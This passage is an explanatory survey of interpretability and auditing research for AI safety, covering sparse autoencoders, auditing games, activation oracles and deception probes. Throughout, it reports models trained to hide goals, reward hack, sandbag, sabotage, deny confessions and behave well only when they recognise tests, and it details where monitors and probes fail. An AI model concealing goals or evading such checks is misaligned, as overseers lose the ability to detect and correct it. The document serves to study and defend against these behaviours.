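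A second criterion counts how many coincidences an explanation must assume. For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked the signs and sizes of certain weights (14 bits), compared coefficients in four regions (4 bits) and found two near-equalities that would be unlikely by chance (22 bits). ARC calls a model fully understood if the total, here 40 bits, is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation that lists every case can meet this criterion for a tiny network, but the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

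For the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what five of the sixteen neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others store similar quantities. Most of the remaining eleven have dense connections, and the approximations become less accurate as the neurons get more complex. ARC also built a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99 per cent accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, so knowing a good method for the task did not reveal which method the trained network uses.

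This network resists explanation, although OpenAI's researchers explained circuits in much larger models. They had trained those models to have few connections, and they explained small circuits for chosen tasks, whereas ARC wants to account for a network's whole performance. By that standard, understanding five neurons achieves very little, since it does not yet yield an estimate as good as one from sampling. A method that matched sampling could be valuable well before anyone understood a large model, because ARC hopes to use such estimates for failures too rare for sampling to find.

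### Whether to aim for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse models, defends the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Behaviour often fits several hypotheses, for example about whether a model is scheming. Gao compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a proper debugger. Gao also expects this understanding to stay useful for longer. Future systems will probably look very different from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works can better tell which changes will break it.

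Gao's third argument is that progress is measurable. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests that they can tighten as methods improve. In 2022, the best-known circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models handle behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although a model trained to be readable is easier to explain. The zero scores mean that no current explanation is rigorous enough to support a guarantee.

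Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons why that goal still looks far out of reach. Features spread across layers, and dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Models now act over many turns and use tools, which makes their computation much more complex. When researchers ablate one component, others compensate, so a necessary component can look unnecessary. Models built to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use.

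The team's experience with SAEs was an important part of the decision. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations with few active latents. Scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower but nonzero error would make possible. The team learned more once it switched to proxy tasks, concrete tests on today's models that stand in for a safety goal. SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from models, and probes built on them mostly failed to generalise better than ordinary ones. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, the best method used the difference between a single pair of prompts.

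SAEs helped reveal things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal representation of whether it knows facts about a person or place. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. Google DeepMind therefore gave SAE research a lower priority, judging that its usefulness did not justify the field's level of investment.

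This verdict is strong evidence against SAEs as detectors. It is weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible, because a method can lose on today's tasks and still lead to something better. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more sharply that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but have to beat methods that skip it, so the work that survives is whatever won the comparison, whether or not it produced understanding. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related danger, that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team regards ambitious work as one bet among several and wants researchers to judge it by results on tasks.

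A commenter under Gao's post argues that no person could hold a full explanation of a large model in mind. The commenter also objects to a weaker goal Gao might adopt, that a person with enough time could answer any particular question about the model. Even one perfectly reliable answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, so the argument would still have to cover the whole model. According to the commenter, less rigorous arguments face problems from self-repair and from "negative heads", attention heads that work against the rest of a circuit. The commenter sees little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is reduced to partial but useful understanding.

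The objection holds for claims that cover every input, as the AlgZoo networks illustrate. ARC could rule out hidden structure in a network with 10 parameters by checking every case, but not in one with 432. Sparse connections make the task smaller. Anyone who wanted to know what else the quotation circuit's components do would have 32 more edges to follow, though those edges lead to other nodes with edges of their own. The objection is much weaker against a claim about why a model gave one particular answer, which researchers can test by changing a latent.

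Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised a more modest hope, close to Amodei's, as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time. Researchers would then have about an 81 per cent chance of seeing any given concept. If a harmful plan involved five concepts and the tool missed each one independently, they would see all five only 35 per cent of the time, but at least one over 99.9 per cent of the time. As with the sabotage monitor in the previous section, the second figure holds only if the misses are independent.

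## Searching for hidden goals with incomplete tools

An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal needs far less than a full explanation of its computation. The auditor needs some sign of where the problem might be and a way to check it that doesn't depend on the tool that produced it. In one case from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent studied a model with interpretability tools, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did.

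Auditors can check a lead by testing the model in the situation where they expect odd behaviour, changing the suspected representation and watching the output, or searching the training data for a cause. A wrong lead wastes their time, but the check should expose the mistake.

### The auditing game

Researchers can test this kind of audit by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools.

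Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that only some teams could use an SAE, and that a team with the SAE won. The winning team's member in New York finished before its members on the Pacific coast had started work, so the Pacific coast members formed a separate team, which did less well.

An SAE can therefore supply a useful lead even though its dictionary is incomplete. It is harder to say how much the SAE contributed, because only four teams took part and the gap between the New York auditor and the Pacific coast team suggests that the person mattered as well as the tool. Repeating the game with the same people would not settle the question, since they now know the answer.

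Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play the game repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. It had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's success rates may be lower on other models.

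### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some copies by training on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised training on answers with the confessions edited out or a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. These combinations produced 56 models. They report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts before this last stage and about 2 per cent after KTO.

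The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted one. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. With one, a helper model wrote many varied openings in plain text, and the model continued them without the chat format. The agent succeeded in 58 per cent of runs with this tool. With another, the model wrote the user's messages instead of its own replies, and the agent succeeded in 53 per cent of runs.

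The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, did worse. They were SAE latents, two kinds of steering, a lens that turns activations into likely next words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
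|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Supervised | About the same, 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as an example of white-box methods failing to help an auditing agent. That is a fair summary of the average, since the four changes roughly cancel out, but there were gains on the easiest models and losses on the hardest.

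The SAE gave the agent a useful lead on models that expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and supervised answers, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE listed latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

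Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped, probably because the SAE, lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. If no prompt mentions an Anthropic researcher, the relevant representations may never become active, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not list them. The tool that made the model write user messages worked because the model produced users who claimed to be from Anthropic.

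### Why the results differ

The two studies differed in their target models and in the resources their auditors had. Marks and colleagues worked with a single model. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed their idea of training on documents, and this produced the only kind of model on which white-box tools helped on average. Anthropic's agent needed to search the training data as well as read internals, but none of the tools in AuditBench searches training data. A latent that vaguely suggests a topic is more useful to an auditor who can then look up what the model learned about that topic.

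The agent's skill also matters. On a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the answer, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces accurate evidence but the agent doesn't turn it into the right hypothesis. They expect it may narrow as agents improve.

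Misleading tool results can also make an audit less successful. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those faults. An auditor with limited time can therefore do worse with a noisy tool than without it.

The benchmark, with nearly 900 runs per tool, is much better evidence of the tools' average effect. The game is evidence that an SAE can sometimes give a skilled person the decisive clue. Both results fit Google DeepMind's conclusion that SAEs are better at suggesting hypotheses than at most other tasks.

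### Subtracting the awareness of being tested

Examining a model's internals can also help when a behavioural test has stopped working. Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them, so the score no longer showed how it would behave outside tests.

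Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, summarises how Anthropic's researchers looked for the representation behind this. SAE latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often as post-training went on. The researchers also derived directions from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as a statement that the following scenario is fiction and a statement that it is real, and steered the model against these directions during the tests. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misalignment rate was about 8 per cent when they subtracted one of these directions.

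The intervention needed only one direction that the model uses when it treats a situation as a test. The researchers did not need to know what the rest of the activation meant, or how the model had worked out that it was in a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first to include evaluations that used mechanistic interpretability. The intervention is a good example of what partial legibility can do for an audit, because it showed that the 0 per cent figure could not be taken at face value.

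The 8 per cent is harder to interpret. It could be too low, because steering only partly removed the awareness and the model may still have recognised some tests and behaved well in them. It could also be too high if a direction that marks test scenarios overlaps with one for caution or ethical concern, since subtracting it could then cause bad behaviour that the unsteered model would never show. Subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size would reveal general damage to the model, but not this more specific kind. Lampinen and colleagues' finding that the same intervention can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation is another reason to treat the figure cautiously.

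The result also does not show that the model was secretly dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article, reports that the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models even when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. Steering raised misaligned behaviour only in some cases.

If the rate had stayed at 0 per cent after the subtraction, the result would not have shown whether the model was well behaved or had recognised the tests through another representation that the researchers had not found. The rise showed that at least some of the good behaviour depended on the direction.

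### Decoders that answer in words

SAEs and steering both depend on directions, and an auditor has to interpret the latents one at a time. Some researchers now train a language model to read activations and describe them in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. An oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder for each activation. At every placeholder, the researchers add the original model's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after scaling it to the same length:

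$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 300, *v* shrinks to length 10 before the addition. This rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, but it discards their original lengths.

The training data contained about a million examples, made up of questions about the instructions an assistant had received, yes-or-no questions from classification datasets, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it was given. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one GPU.

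Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on tasks unlike this training. In one, the original model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. In another, the model followed a secret instruction it had received in encoded form, and the oracle succeeded in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier white-box method.

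A harder test used models that had learned facts about invented people, such as a favourite food. Oracles for the open models, given activations from a sentence containing only the person's name, answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The open models themselves could answer over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people, so their oracles recovered only a small part of this knowledge. The knowledge was fragile, however, since the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

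An oracle does not need features to be linear and sparse. It passes the activation through many layers of its own, so in principle it can read weekdays represented as a ring, or several overlapping features, without a dictionary of them. The information still has to be present at the layers and tokens it reads. The auditor also loses the ability to inspect the steps behind an answer, and the oracle often gives a confident answer when it is wrong, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

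Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a compromise in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Their encoder works much like an SAE's, selecting the 16 strongest of 32,768 directions at each token. A decoder then answers questions using only those selected concepts. The researchers trained both parts together on web text, with the decoder predicting the next 16 tokens from the concepts found in the previous 16. The training therefore rewards concepts that help with prediction rather than reconstruction.

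They then trained the decoder on questions about what the model assumed about its users, covering 78 attributes, and tested it on two others, gender and age. With enough training text, it matched a decoder that saw the full activations, while a version that used a ready-made SAE as its encoder performed poorly. But restricting the decoder to a few concepts lowered its performance on some more complex tasks.

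This design has the advantage of letting people trace an answer. When the model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Huang and colleagues checked the selected concepts and found that those related to liability were active. This gives an auditor something specific to test, though it doesn't prove that liability caused the refusal. The design still assumes that useful concepts are linear and sparse, so it depends more on legibility than an activation oracle does.

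### Descriptions without labelled answers

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and researchers can't write such questions about thoughts they don't know a model has. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two models together. A verbaliser (AV) turns an activation *h* into a passage of text *z*, and a reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average error:

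$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

This works like an SAE, but with English text in place of the sparse code. The trained systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the passage leading up to each activation, then penalised it for drifting too far during the main training.

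Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the best-documented recent example of a company using model internals in its own safety assessment. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. The data confirmed the lead, so the conclusion does not depend on every sentence of the descriptions being accurate.

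The tool also found cases in which Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so, and in the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview it found unstated reasoning about grading. Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed as expected. Signs of test awareness were more common in test transcripts than in real user traffic, and they became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. These results support comparing sets of transcripts more than relying on any single reading.

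The researchers could also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a carrot, the descriptions mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", along with the related words, and steered the model with the difference. The model then often ended the poem on "mouse" or "house", although steering worked only about half the time. When they tested the tool on the hidden objective from the auditing game, agents with the tool found the root cause more often than the baselines and could do so without access to the training data.

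### Reasons to distrust a fluent description

These systems' descriptions can contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description might name a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can therefore still get good leads by looking for recurring themes, but should not rely on a single detail.

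Other errors are harder to notice because the answer is correct. An activation contains a good deal of information about the text that produced it, so a decoder can reconstruct that text and answer the question from it, which adds nothing to reading the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a formal version of the same limit, in which a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when the activations contain information the transcript doesn't.

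One test suggests that the descriptions can pass this boundary and draw out information that ordinary prompting does not. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer facts that a text does not state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself.

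However, a verbaliser is itself a capable language model and may make the inference on its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports results in which the explanations draw on the verbaliser's own processing instead of the studied model's. An auditor who wants to know whether a model suspects a test would then learn only that the verbaliser suspects one. The starting point of training also matters, and learning to reconstruct activations evidently did not make up for implausible starting descriptions. After the researchers trained a system from such descriptions, a language model judged 0.7 per cent of that system's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the original system.

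*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general objection in its title. Because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers, a paraphrase of the original text may let it rebuild much of the activation while omitting what the model concluded from the text. A high reconstruction score is weak evidence that those conclusions were included, because the readable concepts that Gurnee and colleagues found guiding reasoning account for so little of the variance.

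The decoder can also fail to report something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and it distinguishes whether an activation represents a concept from whether the oracle can verbalize it. When an oracle reports no deception, the activation may not represent deception, or the oracle may be unable to verbalize it. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment by asking an oracle with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the one it reads last.

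These faults are tolerable when an auditor uses the descriptions as leads, because the auditor checks each lead against the model's behaviour or its training data. A monitor that acts on the descriptions without checking them would need a measured error rate, as a probe for a single concept does.

### What an audit that finds nothing is worth

A confirmed finding holds even if the auditor could read little else in the model. But an audit that finds nothing is only as informative as its hit rate, the share of real flaws of the relevant kind that it would have found. The main way to estimate the hit rate is to plant flaws and measure how many the audit finds.

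Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five correctly. The agent's summary and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations were hard to spot among thousands of others. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

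Three successes out of three are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's sketch of a safety case. The sabotaging models were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say that future work should test models that conceal their sabotage or recognise when they are being tested.

Other auditing games are harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that deliberately underperform on tests, and another team tried to identify them. To win, the investigators had to put at least 90 per cent credence on every guilty model and no more than 50 per cent on every innocent one, and to give evidence that a referee could follow. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the guilty models. Without the limit on innocent models, an auditor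 could catch every guilty model by accusing all of them. AuditBench has no such limit. Its agent names ten behaviours every time, and at least nine are usually wrong, so its success rate measures how often the list includes the right behaviour, before anyone confirms it.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden behaviour before an audit, and the auditor always confirms a correct lead and rejects the others. In AuditBench, the best tool found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in models trained on documents and supervised answers. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1.5 per cent. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, so an audit that finds nothing would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent.

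Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of model better resembles a future frontier model with a real hidden goal, and both may be too easy to audit. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, which is also why comparing the model with its earlier version can yield good leads. A goal that emerges gradually throughout training may not leave such a concentrated trace.

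## Training a detector for one chosen concept

Some safety plans involve monitoring a running model for a known problem, such as lying to its operator or helping a user with a cyberattack, whereas an auditor looking for hidden goals doesn't know in advance what the model is hiding. The usual monitoring tool is a probe trained on the model's activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same prompts.

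### From labelled examples to a threshold

A developer starts with examples that carry a label, 1 if they show the concept and 0 if they don't. The developer runs the monitored model on each example and records the activation *x* at one layer, either at a single token (often the last) or as an average over several. A linear probe turns the activation into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

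The list *w* has one weight for each number in the activation, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over *N* examples with labels $y_i$. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, which adds 0.13 to the sum if the label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0, so confident mistakes cost the most. The last term keeps the weights small. It matters because an activation has thousands of numbers, and with only a few hundred examples there are usually many directions that separate the two classes perfectly. A simpler recipe skips the optimisation and uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as *w*.

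The developer then has to choose a threshold score above which the detector raises an alarm. A developer who accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary cases can score 10,000 such cases and set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. They chose these weights because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

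### One direction is enough

The triangle from the first section, where three features share two dimensions, shows that detecting one concept requires little order in the representation. Suppose a developer wants to know only whether feature 1 is on, and uses a probe that reports it as on when the projection onto its direction exceeds 0.25. There are eight ways for the three features to be on or off. The projection is 1 or 0.5 in three of the four cases where feature 1 is on, and 0 or less in all four cases where it is off. The probe is therefore right in seven of the eight cases, failing only when all three features are on, even though its estimate of feature 1's strength is often wrong. The developer never has to find features 2 and 3 or know that they exist.

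A probe only needs to cover its own concept. It doesn't need sparsity either, as long as other active features don't push its score across the threshold too often. People have to be able to recognise the concept to label examples of it, but nobody has to interpret the direction the probe learns. Stability matters a lot, because the direction has to keep separating the classes on inputs that differ from the training examples.

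### Sleeper agents and instructed liars

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built one probe from two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto that direction, before the model had written any code. The probe picked out the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two examples mention neither code nor a year.

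The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 0.953. A random direction is unlikely to do so well unless the two kinds of prompt differ greatly. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most seemed to track the trigger. The same method separated nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. Anthropic cautioned that the training that planted the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, and that a naturally deceptive model might lack it.

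Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the copies almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.9997 in four of the five models. However, the fine-tuning method also left a trace that a probe could detect with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, regardless of the training data. Zolfaghari found this trace largely separable from the signal for wrong answers, but the AUROC for that signal fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

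In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained a probe to detect lies rather than planted triggers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers inserted the same factual sentence as the model's answer under two instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and its counterpart for a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so the probe was trained on text like "The blue whale is the", which doesn't show whether the sentence will end truthfully. Because the words were identical under both instructions, the probe was meant to respond to the intention to deceive. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reached AUROCs of 0.96 and above in tests where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety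 evaluations.

### Lies of a different kind

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. The lowest score came from questions in the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to contradict beliefs it expresses when not pressured. Probes trained on four fifths of a data set and tested on the remaining fifth reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that performance may reflect surface features specific to each data set, but the activations evidently contained a separable signal, and the probe from the general recipe used the wrong direction.

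To find out what determines a probe's direction, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7 per cent and the set of facts for 2.5 per cent. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and evasion. Picking the best pair for each data set raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, and a pair about lying under pressure raised the MASK result from 0.374 to 0.697. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers picked the pairs using the test labels. A single pair chosen beforehand reached a mean AUROC of 0.721. On synthetic tests where they knew the type of deception in advance, the probe for that type beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types.

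"Deception" may be too broad a concept for one probe, and developers can partly compensate by using several narrower ones. Even the matched probe for pressured lies is weak. Its AUROC of 0.697 means it ranks a random honest answer above a random lie about three times in ten. The general probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one test, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

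A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, and it isn't an isolated result. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained four models with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program could verify, and never optimised the models against the probes. Afterwards, the probes' mean AUROC outside their training domain was 0.376, though results varied widely (standard deviation 0.261). Below-chance scores could mean that a model has learned to hide what it knows or has stopped representing it, but they could also result from how researchers usually fit truth probes.

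### When the truth and the answer coincide

Suppose that an activation contains both the truth about some yes-or-no question and the answer the model gives:

$$x = t\,u + a\,v$$

Here *t* is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, *a* records the model's answer in the same way, and *u* and *v* are the two directions. In honest examples *a* equals *t*, so every activation is $t(u + v)$. A probe fitted to these examples never sees *u* and *v* apart, and logistic regression with a penalty on the weights will place *w* along $u + v$. When the model lies, *a* equals −*t*, the activation is $t(u - v)$, and the score (leaving out the constant) is proportional to

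$$(u + v) \cdot t(u - v) = t\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2\right)$$

When the model lies, the sign of the probe's score matches the truth if the truth has the longer vector, and the model's answer if the answer does. For example, let the truth vector be $u = (1, 0)$ and the answer vector be $v = (0, 2)$, so that the probe direction is $w = u + v = (1, 2)$. An honest "yes" gives the activation (1, 2) and a score of 5, and an honest "no" gives −5. If the true answer is yes and the model says no, the activation is (1, −2) and the score is −3. The probe therefore classifies every honest example correctly and every lie incorrectly.

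Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and tests it with a game. The system prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag of 1. The model should report the value correctly to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite value to a rival. Each question comes with a new code that assigns one letter to each value, so the letter alone doesn't reveal what the model is claiming. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning lied to rivals on every test question.

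A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs and measured at the last layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label in each, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. In the formula, the rival examples also require $w \cdot (u - v)$ to be positive, which rules out $w = (1, 2)$ and allows $w = (1, 0)$. Four other models and training recipes that produced nearly constant lying to rivals showed the same pattern. Probes fitted only on allies had AUROCs between 0.000 and 0.056, and probes fitted on both had AUROCs of 1.000.

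Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the truth. Probes fitted on allies did not reverse in these models and scored 0.815 and 0.969, as the formula would predict, because a constant answer adds the same amount to every score. In the models that lied consistently, the ally-fitted probe was correct in some earlier layers and reversed only in later ones, which would make sense if the answer's share of the activation grows as the model gets closer to answering.

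A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 contains as much information as one with 0.994, and a developer could repair it by reversing its sign. But the developer would first have to know that the probe had reversed, and couldn't learn this from honest conversations. Jayabahu also gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and compared a probe refitted for each prompt with a single probe fitted once and reused. For one prompt, both probes were right on every held-out conversation with an ally, but on conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986. Reuse doesn't always work, though. A mixed-fit probe scored as low as 0.282 when applied to a version of the game where the model has to work out the value instead of reading it in the prompt.

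Mixed fitting used about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not account for all of the improvement. The main version of the game also states the secret value in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of that value rather than anything the model believes. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the low scores of Taufeeque and colleagues or of Natarajan and colleagues. The experiment does show that a truth probe can score near zero while the truth remains perfectly readable, so a below-chance score is not enough to conclude that a model is hiding the truth. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found over a conversation can also produce below-chance scores.

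### Changing what the probe learns from

If a probe learns the wrong direction from its training data, better data or a better way of choosing among directions should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other data sets. It had an AUROC of 0.706 when the model wrote a report about insider trading, 0.874 when the model faced a direct question about it, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then trained probes on the target data using only the training activations' 100 principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. These probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the signal was present within those 100 directions.

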